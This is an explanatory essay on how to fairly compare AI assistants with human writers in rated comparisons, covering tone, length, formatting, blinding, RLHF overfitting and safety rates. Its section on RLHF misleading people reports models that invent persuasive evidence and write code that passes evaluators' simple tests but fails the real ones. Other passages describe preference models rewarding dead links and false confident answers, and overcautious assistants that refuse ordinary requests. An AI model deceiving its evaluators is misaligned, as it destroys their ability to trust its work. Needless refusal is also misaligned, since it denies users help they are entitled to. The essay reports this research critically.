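Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They asked five language models for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and added hidden instructions to some of the requests. One told the model to be cautious and uncertain, "as if you are unfamiliar with the topic", and another to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Two more asked for simple or complex language.

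Separate groups of crowdworkers judged the 1,500 answers. One group scored overall quality from 1 to 5 using whatever criteria they thought important, another marked specific kinds of error, and a third scored assertiveness and complexity. Because the models' instructions might change how many mistakes they really made, the researchers also annotated 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The table shows the share of answers in which each group found factual errors, excluding refusals.

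| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Hosking and colleagues counted the fewest factual errors in the cautious answers, while crowdworkers counted the most in them. The researchers noticed that cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

The instructions told crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned 60p for checking two answers for seven kinds of error, and their median pay of over £13 an hour implies that they usually took less than three minutes, which is too little time to verify much.

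The researchers' figures are rough, because 300 examples spread over five kinds of answer leave at most about 60 of each. The difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is only two or three answers. The researchers also knew what they were testing. Neither problem is likely to explain a gap as large as the one between 2.2% and 24.6%.

Hosking and colleagues found that quality scores had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness scores and 0.53 with complexity scores. They acknowledge that good answers may also sound more confident, so the 0.68 correlation can't show that a confident tone makes raters like an answer. Good answers were also more likely to score high on assertiveness because raters were asked how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was, and a good answer is usually more persuasive.

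The cautious instruction also changed the content of answers. One model normally gave a recipe when asked how to make sloe gin, but under the cautious instruction it said it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make regular gin instead. A rater who marked that answer down was reacting to its content as well as its tone. The assertive instruction raised quality scores only slightly, which suggests that sounding more assertive raises an answer's score less than the 0.68 might imply.

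An earlier experiment in the same paper suggests why raters miss errors. Crowdworkers sometimes saw an answer the model had written for a different request. They rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also tended to mark it as factually wrong, although they were instructed to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form an overall impression, which then influences their more specific judgments.

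Crowdworkers in that experiment marked factual errors in 8.3% of the human-written texts, compared with 4.2% to 6.9% of the texts from the four models. The researchers themselves checked only model answers from the later experiment, so the human writers may have made more mistakes or only sounded less sure.

In a comparison with human writers, a confident tone will often favor the model, especially against a writer who admits ignorance, like the one who answered Anthropic's fracking question. Researchers can reduce this bias by having someone with enough time check the facts in both answers. They can also have a separate group rate how confident each answer sounds, then check whether the model still leads when the ratings are equal.

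### Length

Models often write much more than people do. In *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, clinicians' replies averaged 254 characters and the AI's averaged 1,471. Raters were more satisfied with the AI's replies, but we can't tell from the average lengths alone how much of the difference in satisfaction came from length.

One way to control for length is to match it. Nov, Singh and Mann (2023), in *Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test*, asked ChatGPT to use about as many words as the human reply. The other is to fit length as a variable:

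P(model preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × d))

Here d is the number of extra words in the model's answer, b measures how much each extra word helps, and a is the model's lead when the lengths are equal. If, for example, a is 0.1 and b is 0.003, a model that writes 100 more words than the person wins 60% of the time, but it would win only 52.5% at equal length. Stiennon and colleagues' larger summarizing model kept a clear lead over human summaries after a correction for length.

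The formula works only if the lengths overlap. If nearly every model answer is several times as long as the human one, an estimate for equal lengths is mostly guesswork. The formula also assumes that each extra word has the same effect. In the study of patient messages, clinicians' longer replies got higher satisfaction scores than their shorter ones, but length made no detectable difference among the AI's much longer replies. This may be because extra words help patients less as a reply gets longer.

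Researchers disagree about whether extra length is a bias to remove. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) directly tested how length affects the choices of practicing lawyers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote legal documents at three levels of quality, and the better document in each pair was nearly always the longer one. The researchers later replaced the weaker document in some pairs with a new version longer than the better one. Twelve of the original lawyers judged 300 of these pairs again, and the better document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

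If being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it, the better document's win rate at equal length would be 57%, halfway between its win rates when longer and when shorter. About two-thirds of its original lead over 50% would then be associated with length. This estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 57% for the share of the lead that remains.

Yang and colleagues do not conclude that the lawyers were biased. The longer documents may have contained more useful analysis, and rewriting the weaker ones may have improved them in other ways. The size of the length gap also seemed to matter little. In the original comparisons, lawyers preferred the better document 64% of the time when the gap was smallest and 66% when it was largest. They may have responded to which document was longer rather than by how much, which the formula above would describe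 badly.

Ratings suggest that patients welcome some extra length. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, patients rated the length of answers to questions about weight-loss surgery from 1 (far too short) to 5 (far too long). Physicians' answers averaged 2.4 and the model's 3.4. Cutting the model's answers to the physicians' length would have made the comparison look fairer but removed text that patients wanted.

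*One Bias After Another* (2026), a paper on preference models, notes that existing corrections for length often go too far. It suggests requiring only that a wrong answer not beat a right one just because it is wordier, which is a more useful standard than ignoring length altogether.

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) asked five AI models to choose between pairs of answers to test whether they favour length or completeness. Some pairs contain an answer and a version nearly three times as long that adds no new facts. Others contain a full answer and a version cut to about 40% of its length. A judge that favours length for its own sake will choose the padded answer, while one that favours completeness will choose only the uncut one. Three models tended to prefer the padded answer, one was neutral and one slightly preferred the unpadded one, but all five nearly always chose the full answer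 over the cut version.

Researchers could give human raters the same kinds of pairs before comparing assistants with human writers. They should also report the win rate with and without a length correction. Someone choosing a product needs the uncorrected figure if its users will receive the long answers, while the corrected figure is more useful for judging whether the model writes better at the same length.

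### Formatting and citations

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), the largest recent analysis of formatting, covers about 137,000 votes in French on 116 models. The votes come from Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Bold text had the strongest link with winning of any formatting feature. After adjustment for length, language and the models involved, one standard deviation more bold text went with 11% higher odds of winning. For two otherwise equal answers, that would raise a 50% win rate to about 52.6%. Headings had a smaller effect, and lists had no clear effect. More varied vocabulary had a stronger link with winning than bold text, with 17% higher odds.

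Formatting may sway voters, or better models may organize their answers better. Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking. If the adjustment had mainly removed a bias, the new ranking might have matched independent tests of ability more closely. Instead, the ranking's correlation with a broad index of capabilities fell from 0.72 to 0.64 after the adjustment. This comparison covered only 38 models, so it is weak evidence that the adjustment made the ranking worse.

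Bold text also mattered much less in longer conversations. It was associated with 16% higher odds of winning when people voted after one message, but only 3% higher odds when they voted after several. People who continue a conversation may read more carefully, but since they choose whether to continue, they may also differ in other ways.

Zilinskas and colleagues say that settling the question would take an experiment that varies the presentation but keeps the content fixed. Soumik ran a tiny one, giving two people 30 pairs of answers with the same content, one formatted with headings, bold text and the like and the other in plain prose. The two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time, which is too close to 50% to rule out chance with so few choices. Four of the five AI judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time, so formatting is a much bigger danger when an AI model does the judging.

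Formatting usually favors the model over human writers, who may be typing into a plain text box. Researchers can remove the formatting from both answers or give the writers the same formatting tools. Removing it makes less sense when the task calls for a specific layout, such as a comparison chart.

Citations have a less obvious effect. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analyzed 12,249 choices that researchers had made between AI answers to scientific questions. They counted each answer's citations and measured how evenly these were spread across sources. An answer that cited one paper four times would score lowest on this measure of variety, below one that cited four papers once each.

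Among expert readers, a typical increase in variety raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while a typical increase in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points. Length made no significant difference. In a smaller set of 169 choices, the readers also penalized answers whose citations did not match the reference list.

The four AI judges had a stronger preference for variety, worth 5 to 7.5 points, but differed over the number of citations. One penalized extra citations by nearly 13 points, while two showed no significant preference.

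Human raters may therefore be slightly less likely to choose answers from a model that adds a citation to every sentence. But every answer in the larger set had at least one citation, so the results don't show what happens when a model cites sources and a human writer cites none. For that comparison, researchers could require both sides to cite sources, or remove the citations and have someone else check the facts.

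### Physicians and ChatGPT

Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, took 195 questions from a Reddit forum where physicians answer medical questions and put them to ChatGPT. A team of health professionals compared the physicians' answers with ChatGPT's, seeing them in random order and without names, according to HealthDay (2023), a medical news service. The review *Leveraging Generative AI and Large Language Models* reports that the professionals preferred ChatGPT's answers in 78.6% of 585 evaluations and also rated them higher for quality and empathy.

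Two years later, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, tested how much the supposed author mattered. They took 65 of the same questions and recruited people online to imagine being the patient. Each person read one answer and was told that a physician or a chatbot had written it, regardless of who really had. The 1,454 people in the analysis gave these average empathy scores, on a scale from 1 to 5.

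| Real author | "A chatbot wrote this" | "A physician wrote this" |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.30 | 3.65 |
| Physician | 2.33 | 2.58 |

ChatGPT's answers scored about a point higher than the physicians' under either label. Labelling an answer as a physician's raised its score by about 0.3 points, regardless of who wrote it. Ratings of quality, trust and liking followed the same pattern. The label affected trust more than the other ratings, adding 0.36 points, while ChatGPT's lead on trust was 0.82 points.

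ChatGPT led in empathy by 0.72 points when the answers had true labels, and by about one point when both carried the same label. Revealing who wrote each answer would therefore have reduced ChatGPT's lead without reversing it.

Eleven student coders who didn't know the source of the answers scored them for 13 features. They found that ChatGPT's answers were more structured and reassuring, and acknowledged patients' feelings more. The largest difference was that the physicians' answers seemed more rushed, scoring 2.4 out of 3 compared with 1.1 for ChatGPT's. Some of these features are more than style, because a frightened patient may need reassurance as well as information.

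The physicians were volunteers answering strangers on a public forum, so they had good reason to be brief. Ruben and colleagues warn that these replies probably don't represent how physicians write to their own patients. The researchers also did not check whether the answers were medically correct. Krichevsky and colleagues found that physicians almost always preferred human answers about medicines, but point out that the questions in their study were complex and came mostly from other physicians.

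The analysis also left out 1,030 of the 2,484 people recruited, including those who couldn't say who had supposedly written the answer. That left 978 people who had read the physician label and only 476 who had read the chatbot label. The imbalance may reflect how the researchers assigned people to groups. But if more people failed the check after reading the chatbot label, the two remaining groups may not be fully comparable.

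### When removing names is not enough

*Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2024) found a much larger effect when people compared two labeled texts side by side. Crowdworkers chose between human and AI versions of Wikipedia introductions, news summaries and persuasive paragraphs of roughly similar length. Some saw no labels, some saw true labels, and some saw swapped labels. The table gives the share who preferred the human text.

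| Task | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductions | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% |
| Summaries | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% |
| Persuasion | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% |

The human introductions won nearly two-thirds of comparisons under a true label and fewer than one-third under a false one, though the text was the same. True labels raised the win rate by about 15 percentage points over the unlabeled result. The paper describes this as an increase of around 30%, which is a relative figure.

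Raters judge AI text less favorably when it is labeled as AI-written. Removing the label solves this problem only if raters can't identify the source themselves. Raters in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* said they had guessed the source from repetitive wording, uniform sentence length, punctuation, bullet lists and the number of references. The physicians in Krichevsky and colleagues' study identified ChatGPT's unlabeled answers almost every time.

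Zhu and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how much this could matter. If half the raters guess correctly and half guess wrong, and a guess has the same effect as a label, the human introductions would win about 48% of the time, almost the same as without labels. The prejudice against AI would hurt both sides equally. If 80% guess correctly, the human introductions would win 58%:

0.8 × 64.8% + 0.2 × 31.6% ≈ 58%

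That is probably an overestimate, because a private guess is likely to have less effect than a printed label. But even half of this shift, about five points, would reduce a 56% win rate, like the one in Anthropic's comparison, to about 51%.

Researchers can remove some clues to an answer's source before raters see it. *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* describes a German study that asked the chatbot to write as if it were a physician and deleted phrases such as "I am an online chatbot". In a live test, delays can also reveal the source because a person usually takes longer to reply, so both answers should appear at the same time. Their order should be random for each pair, because raters could learn the pattern if the model's answer always came first. Position itself hardly mattered on the French website, where the model in the first position won 49.9% of the votes.

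After raters choose, the researchers should ask them which answer they think a person wrote and how sure they are. Asking earlier would draw attention to the source. Zhu and colleagues asked before the choice. Their raters who saw unlabeled texts guessed correctly about half the time for introductions and persuasion and 57% of the time for summaries.

Blinding can fail on individual prompts even when average accuracy is close to 50%. In *When ELIZA meets therapists*, people correctly identified therapists' replies 56% of the time and ChatGPT's 51% of the time. But 78% recognised the therapist's reply in one situation, and only 39% did in another. Researchers should report accuracy for each prompt as well as the average.

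Researchers should report the model's win rate separately for raters who correctly guessed which answer came from the AI and those who guessed wrong. Suppose the model wins 42% of comparisons in the first group and 66% in the second. Raters may have marked down whichever answer they thought came from an AI, or they may have preferred one answer and assumed that a person wrote it. The split alone can't distinguish these explanations.

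Researchers can ask people who are not taking part in the comparison to guess the source of each answer. They can then compare the model's win rate on prompts where its style reveals the source with its win rate on the other prompts. The two sets of prompts may differ in other ways, so the most direct test of prejudice is still to assign the source labels at random, as Ruben and colleagues did, and tell the participants afterwards.

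## Errors that raters miss, and models trained on raters' choices

Even when raters can't tell which answer came from the model, an RLHF assistant has an advantage over a human writer, because its developers trained it to win this kind of vote. The training rewarded whatever made people pick an answer. The assistant therefore learns to make fewer of the mistakes that raters notice, but a convincing mistake that they miss scores as high as a correct answer.

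Anthropic also chose the human writers for its 2022 comparison partly on approval, by hiring people with good reviews. But those reviews came from other clients, and the writers, unlike the model, had not practiced on half a million prompts with a score for every reply.

### Where training and testing overlap

A test can share its raters, its criteria or its preference model with the training, and each overlap needs a different remedy.

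If the people who supplied the training choices also judge the test, the model may have learned their personal tastes. Anthropic's rankers came from the same pool as the people who supplied its training choices. The remedy is to hire new raters, as OpenAI did in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced an early RLHF assistant called InstructGPT. Raters who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences to those who had, and also strongly preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3. The researchers also divided their training raters into five groups, trained preference models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of choices by the group left out, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. Personal taste therefore probably explains little of InstructGPT's success,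 although the new raters came from the same suppliers and may have missed the same errors.

New raters don't help if the criteria leave something out. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes the earlier summarizing project whose raters and researchers disagreed about quality. Its model beat human-written summaries 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news articles, mostly by copying whole sentences from the source. The researchers told raters to penalize inaccuracy and repetition but didn't mention copying. Copied sentences are usually accurate and quick to check, so raters could work fast by mainly looking for copying.

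The paper warns that it is "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people who trained it. Here, though, the criteria were probably the main problem, since an untrained rule that copied the first three sentences beat the human summaries 97% and 89% of the time. New raters with the same instructions would probably have made the same choices.

The preference model can also help choose the answer that raters see. WebGPT used the answer its model ranked best out of 64, and Anthropic used the one ranked in the middle of 17, where the effect was much smaller. Picking an answer at random removes the model's influence on this choice.

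### What Anthropic's raters and preference models rewarded

Bai and colleagues report that crowdworkers often preferred replies containing links that didn't work, even though Anthropic asked for honest replies. The researchers call such links one of the simplest possible lies to debunk. A preference model trained on these choices can learn to reward replies with dead links.

The researchers also tested their preference models on pairs of replies that Anthropic staff had written to represent better and worse behavior. In one pair, a user asks how US presidential elections work. The better reply admits that it doesn't know and suggests a Google search. The worse one claims to have found the answer on a government website, then says that there are 270 electors and that a candidate needs at least 250 to win. There are in fact 538 electors, and a candidate needs 270.

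The preference models chose the better reply in 86% of all the pairs, but in three pairs they strongly preferred the worse one. In each of the three, the better reply admitted ignorance, while the other sounded thorough but was misleading. In the worst case, the reply they preferred was a false account.

The preference models may have misjudged the replies in the elections example because people wrote both, and the models had learned only from model-written text. The honest reply was also nearly useless, so a rater who believed the longer one would have had good reason to choose it. Only checking the numbers would have changed that choice.

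The HH preference model also usually scored the professional writers' replies below the assistants', which the researchers thought might largely reflect overfitting (learning to score well with the preference model rather than to satisfy people). The formula that converts scores into predicted choices allows a rough check. Crowdworkers preferred the assistant 56% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 0.24 points. A typical lead of a full point would predict a win rate of about 73%, far above the actual one. Preference-model scores therefore can't replace human votes in a comparison with writers, because only the assistants were trained to raise them.

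### The split-data test

To measure overfitting, Bai and colleagues split their crowdworkers' choices in half and trained a separate preference model on each half. They used the first model's scores to train an assistant and the second model only to check the assistant's replies. Both models' scores should rise if training improves the replies, but the first model's scores should rise more if the assistant is exploiting that model's quirks.

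The two scores agreed closely for about the first 150,000 training samples, after which the training preference model gave the higher score. Larger preference models were more robust than smaller ones.

The test detects quirks specific to one half of the data, but the researchers don't consider it conclusive because the two preference models could share the same weaknesses. Both halves came from the same pool of crowdworkers. If those crowdworkers liked dead links, both preference models could learn to reward them, and the scores would rise together while the replies got worse.

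Bai and colleagues describe a more rigorous method of saving copies of the assistant at several points in training and having crowdworkers compare them. When they did this, crowdworkers preferred the later copies, but the gains did not match the preference model's predictions.

Stiennon and colleagues had done something similar, using human-written summaries for comparison. They trained a series of models with increasingly strong optimization for a preference model's score. People's preference for the models' summaries rose at first and then fell, until higher scores went with summaries that people liked less. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes this rise and fall as a common result of training against a fixed preference model.

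This kind of failure is less of a danger to a comparison with human writers than it sounds, because the model's win rate falls if raters can see that its answers have got worse. A misleading win requires a flaw that the preference model rewards and the raters miss.

An equivalent of the split-data test with fresh human raters would split the people instead of the data. Researchers would divide raters at random into groups A and B, then train one assistant on each group's choices. Both groups would compare both assistants with the same human-written answers. Here is an invented result:

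| Assistant trained on | Win rate with group A | Win rate with group B |
|---|---|---|
| Group A's choices | 60% | 55% |
| Group B's choices | 54% | 59% |

Each assistant does about five points better with the raters whose choices it was trained on. The fair figures are 55% and 54%, from raters whose choices the assistant was not trained on.

A cheaper version would use several copies of one assistant, saved at different points in its training, and a new set of raters from a different recruitment website. If later copies beat the writers more often with the old raters but not with the new ones, the assistant is learning the old raters' tastes. Neither version can find errors that both groups miss, so researchers would also have to send some of the pairs to people with the time and knowledge to check them.

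### Programmers and wrong answers

Programming questions are useful for studying missed errors because people can often run the code to see whether an answer works. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) compared the free 2023 version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, with Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. They checked ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions against the human answers marked as accepted on the site, official documentation and other sources. They found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers.

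They then gave 12 people with programming experience up to eight questions, each with a ChatGPT answer and a human answer in the same format. ChatGPT's answers to five of the eight were wrong. Participants had 20 minutes and covered about five questions on average. They could search the web and run code but couldn't look at Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT the same question.

Participants failed to identify incorrect answers about 39% of the time. Seven of the 12 said ChatGPT's logical, comprehensive explanations had made them believe a wrong answer. They still preferred the human answers 65% of the time and rated them as more correct, at 4.4 out of 5 compared with 3.2 for ChatGPT's.

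When participants preferred ChatGPT's answer, it was wrong 77% of the time. But the researchers had chosen questions on which ChatGPT was wrong 62.5% of the time, so someone who ignored correctness would have got a similar result. With only about 20 such choices, the gap between the two percentages is about three answers. The figure suggests that these preferences did little to favor correct answers, but it doesn't show that errors made ChatGPT more attractive.

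The study is small, and participants correctly guessed which answer came from ChatGPT about 81% of the time, so their opinion of AI may have affected their choices. But its 39% miss rate can illustrate how much undetected errors might matter. Suppose a model makes a serious mistake in 30 of 100 answers, and the human writers make none. Suppose also that raters always choose the writer when they notice a mistake, and otherwise choose the model 60% of the time. The model wins 42 comparisons if raters notice every mistake, and 49 if they miss 39% of them.

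### Does RLHF make wrong answers more convincing?

Kabir and colleagues' study can't show whether RLHF made ChatGPT's mistakes harder to spot, because it didn't include a version of the model from before that training. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the same models before and after RLHF.

One task was to answer questions about long stories by choosing between two options and arguing for the choice. The other was to write programs. The researchers knew the right answers to the story questions and had a full set of tests for each program. They recruited 35 people on Upwork, who had three minutes to judge each story answer, and 10 university students with Python experience, who had ten minutes to judge each program. They paid raters more for correct judgments.

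The researchers trained the story model once with a preference model for this specific task and once with a general one based on votes comparing chatbots. For programs, they rewarded the model when its code passed the two simplest tests, because their evaluators also tended to write simple tests.

| Task and training signal | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
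|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, specific preference model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general preference model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports a change in correctness of −1.8 for the general preference model. With the task-specific one, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time on a question with two possible answers, more often than if they had guessed at random.

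The evaluators put in as much effort after the training as before. They used the full three minutes on the story questions both times, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained story model invented more persuasive evidence and contradicted itself less. In one programming example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's, but it passed every test the evaluator wrote. It was also harder to read, so the evaluator had to rely on those tests.

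When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for being correct, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. So the problem seems to come from what the training rewards.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast serious doubt on the story results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, for which they inspected the original code and reran part of the experiment. During training, the code cut the stories to roughly a tenth of their average length, and about 86–88% of the shortened versions lacked the information needed to answer the question. The preference models were not given the story at all. The story model usually couldn't learn to be right, and the preference model couldn't reward it for being right, so it could raise its score mainly by learning to sound right.

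Chandna and colleagues gave the full story to both and switched to a newer language model, among other changes. Training with the general preference model now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They then shortened the stories again but kept their other changes. Accuracy improved little, but it no longer fell as the preference model's scores rose, so shortening the stories can't fully explain the original result.

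The critics tested only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human evaluation. Their criticism of the programming experiment is milder. The experiment's code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code. But the critics say in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on programs.

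That version also includes a reply from the original researchers, who argue that shortening inputs is common in training, and that withholding the story from the preference model imitates real raters, who don't have time to check a long source. The second argument is partly convincing, since Anthropic's crowdworkers didn't check much either. But Anthropic's assistant could often raise its score by answering correctly, whereas the story model usually lacked the information to do so.

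The original experiment is still good evidence that a model can learn to fool people who have three or ten minutes to judge its work, but much weaker evidence of how often ordinary RLHF teaches a model this. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a different setting. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase, but the responses also contained more unverified claims, vague wording and other misleading language.

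### Better answers or better persuasion

Training on preferences can make answers more accurate, so a win over human writers is not by itself evidence of deception. Anthropic's larger models improved on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that InstructGPT made up facts less often than GPT-3 on tasks where the answer should come from the supplied text. Chandna and colleagues' corrected story model improved by 23 points. An assistant could beat the writers because its answers are better, because its mistakes are more convincing, or for both reasons.

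To separate these explanations, researchers have to measure approval and correctness on the same answers. This is easiest on tasks with known answers, where they can count how many wrong answers people accept before and after preference training. If approval and correctness both rise, the training has probably improved the answers. If only approval rises and people accept more of the wrong answers, the assistant has become more persuasive. However, tasks with known answers don't resemble much of what people ask an assistant to write.

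For open-ended answers, researchers can give raters reference material and enough time to use it. An encyclopedia would have settled much of the "gaol" comparison. Raters also need to read the text surrounding any quotation, because Wen and colleagues' trained model sometimes supported a wrong answer with selected fragments of the story. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* also suggests asking people to describe what is wrong with a text or propose a correction, which is harder to do from a general impression than picking a winner.

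Experts can audit answers that ordinary raters can't check even with references. They should examine both answers in a random sample of pairs, without knowing who wrote them or which one the raters preferred. Checking only the model's answers would be unfair, because raters miss writers' mistakes too.

Suppose raters prefer the model in 56 of 100 pairs and the writer in the other 44. The experts find that only the model made a serious mistake in 14 of the model's wins, and only the writer made one in 4 of the writer's wins. Reversing those 18 verdicts cuts the model's win rate to 46%, so its lead depended on errors the raters had missed. If the experts had found nine such pairs on each side, the win rate would have stayed at 56%.

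## Comparing harmlessness

Helpfulness comparisons measure the typical reply, but harm often comes from the rare bad one. Suppose a model beats human writers on 560 of 1,000 prompts, but one of its winning replies contains advice that could kill someone. Counting that reply as a loss would lower the win rate only from 56% to 55.9%. Anthropic's practice of keeping the middle-ranked reply out of 17 makes such a failure even less likely to appear in the comparison.

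Ordinary prompts seldom give assistants or human writers a chance to do harm, so researchers have to include provocative ones. Anthropic's comparison with professional writers mostly lacked such prompts. The best answer to a provocative prompt may be a refusal, which a rater who is looking for help may count as a failure. The person harmed may also not be one of the raters, as when a user likes the model's plan for getting even with a neighbour.

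### Anthropic's harm data

Red teaming means deliberately trying to provoke bad behavior. In Anthropic's version, each conversation continued from the reply the crowdworker picked as more harmful, so these conversations tended to get worse. Bai and colleagues warned the crowdworkers that they might see upsetting content and often invited them to switch to the helpfulness task.

Picking the more harmful reply let crowdworkers keep pursuing a trick that worked, which suited Anthropic's other research on harm. Also, in early trials of the opposite rule, some people made mistakes because they found it confusing to provoke harmful replies while choosing the least harmful one.

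The models learned from the data what to avoid, but not what a good reply looks like. A model could probably score very well on these prompts by recognizing a harmful request and answering "I can't answer that." Some early assistants were so cautious that they recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers partly fixed this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. They wanted a model that acted more like a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps talking the user out of it.

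Asking raters to pick the more harmful reply could hide important differences between a model and human writers. Suppose a user threatens to hurt a former partner. The writer calms the user down and suggests someone to call, while the model says only that it can't help. A rater who has to pick the more harmful reply has no good way to record that the writer's was far better. Asking for the better reply solves this, as long as raters know that a reply that helps with the threat should lose.

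Anthropic's harm data was also older than its helpfulness data. About 42,000 of the 44,000 harm comparisons came from its earliest models. The final five weeks of collection used newer models and added 22,000 comparisons about helpfulness and none about harm. So the assistants that were compared with the human writers had learned from recent comparisons about helpfulness but not about harm.

### Worse than a coin toss

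Bai and colleagues tested how much helpfulness and harmlessness conflict by training preference models on different mixtures of the two kinds of data, each containing 42,000 comparisons. Models trained on only one kind did significantly worse than chance at predicting choices in the other kind.

A preference model that had learned nothing relevant about harm would pick the less harmful of two replies about half the time. If a model trained only on helpfulness scores well below that, it has learned to prefer qualities that make some replies more harmful. When a user asks for help with a robbery, for example, the reply with the most useful plan is also the most harmful. A preference model trained only on harmlessness can make the opposite mistake and favor an evasive reply to an ordinary request.

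Preference models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data learned to predict both, despite the conflict between them, and larger models did better. When the researchers gave the harmlessness data ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for the smallest model and only 1.5% for the largest. The researchers suggest that the models may first learn to recognize the kind of request, then apply the matching standard.

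Careful raters can weigh helpfulness against harm in a single "which is better?" vote, so the vote isn't meaningless. But its result depends on how much weight each rater gives to harm, which the vote doesn't record. Suppose 100 prompts ask for help with something dangerous, and the model always helps while the writer always refuses. If 60% of raters reward help and 40% reward refusal, the model wins 60% of the votes. If the instructions then tell all raters to reward refusal, and they comply, the model wins none, even though the replies are the same.

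Separate votes on helpfulness and harm avoid this problem. Anthropic used them to compare its own models and found that the helpful-only model was far easier to provoke into harmful replies than the helpful and harmless (HH) model. It did not test the writers in the same way.

### LaMDA against crowdworkers

Google tested people this way for LaMDA, a chat model it described in 2022. LaMDA was trained on crowdworkers' labels on single replies rather than with RLHF, and it discarded any draft it predicted was likely to be unsafe.

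In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) set rules for replies, covering harm, unfair bias and misinformation. They tested the model on 1,458 turns from conversations in which people had tried to provoke unsafe replies. For comparison, crowdworkers answered a random sample of the test prompts, with instructions to be safe, sensible, specific, interesting and accurate, and to use any tools they needed.

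Three crowdworkers then checked each reply, whether a person or the model had written it. A reply counted as safe if, for every rule, at least two of the three said the reply did not break it. The largest model's safety score rose from 88% to 95.2% after the additional training.

Thoppilan and colleagues write that their models were "still far from" the crowdworkers' performance on safety, but their paper shows the crowdworkers' score only as a line on a chart, without a number. The model scored 95.2%, so the gap was at most 4.8 percentage points. A 4.8% failure rate still means about 70 unsafe replies in 1,458, and if the crowdworkers failed 1% of the time, the model failed nearly five times as often. For rare failures, the violation rate (the share of replies that break a rule) is more informative than the share that pass.

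LaMDA also beat the crowdworkers on interestingness. A rater choosing the better reply overall might have let that outweigh the occasional unsafe reply, but Google scored interestingness and safety separately, so both results were visible.

The researchers warn that the human baseline may be weak, because the crowdworkers had little training and no incentive to write especially good replies. This makes it less impressive that the model beat them on interestingness, but it strengthens the finding that the model did worse on safety, since even people who may not have tried very hard did better.

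One problem with violation rates is that they depend on what raters notice. If a reply subtly breaks one rule and each rater independently has a 60% chance of spotting it, the reply still passes about 35% of the time under Google's two-out-of-three standard. This may favor the side whose violations are harder to see.

What counts as harm also depends on the rules. Google's rules covered slurs and instructions for violence, but also medical advice, investment advice and support for a political candidate. In one conversation in the paper, a user asks whether to buy Ford shares. LaMDA suggests consulting a financial advisor, then apologizes and declines again each time the user insists. A knowledgeable friend who gave a sensible answer would have broken Google's rules. Because each reply is rated either safe or unsafe, a stock tip counts the same as a slur.

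A model that refused everything would probably have a low violation rate. Researchers therefore also need to report how often the assistants and the human writers refuse requests that only sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

A low violation rate is also weak evidence about very rare failures. If a model breaks a rule in 1% of its replies, there is about a 5% chance that 300 replies will contain no violation (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A test with 1,458 prompts will usually miss a failure that happens once in 10,000 replies. Adversarial prompts help by making failures more common, but Thoppilan and colleagues found that most participants discovered common problems rather than rare ones.

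### Advice that takes the user's side

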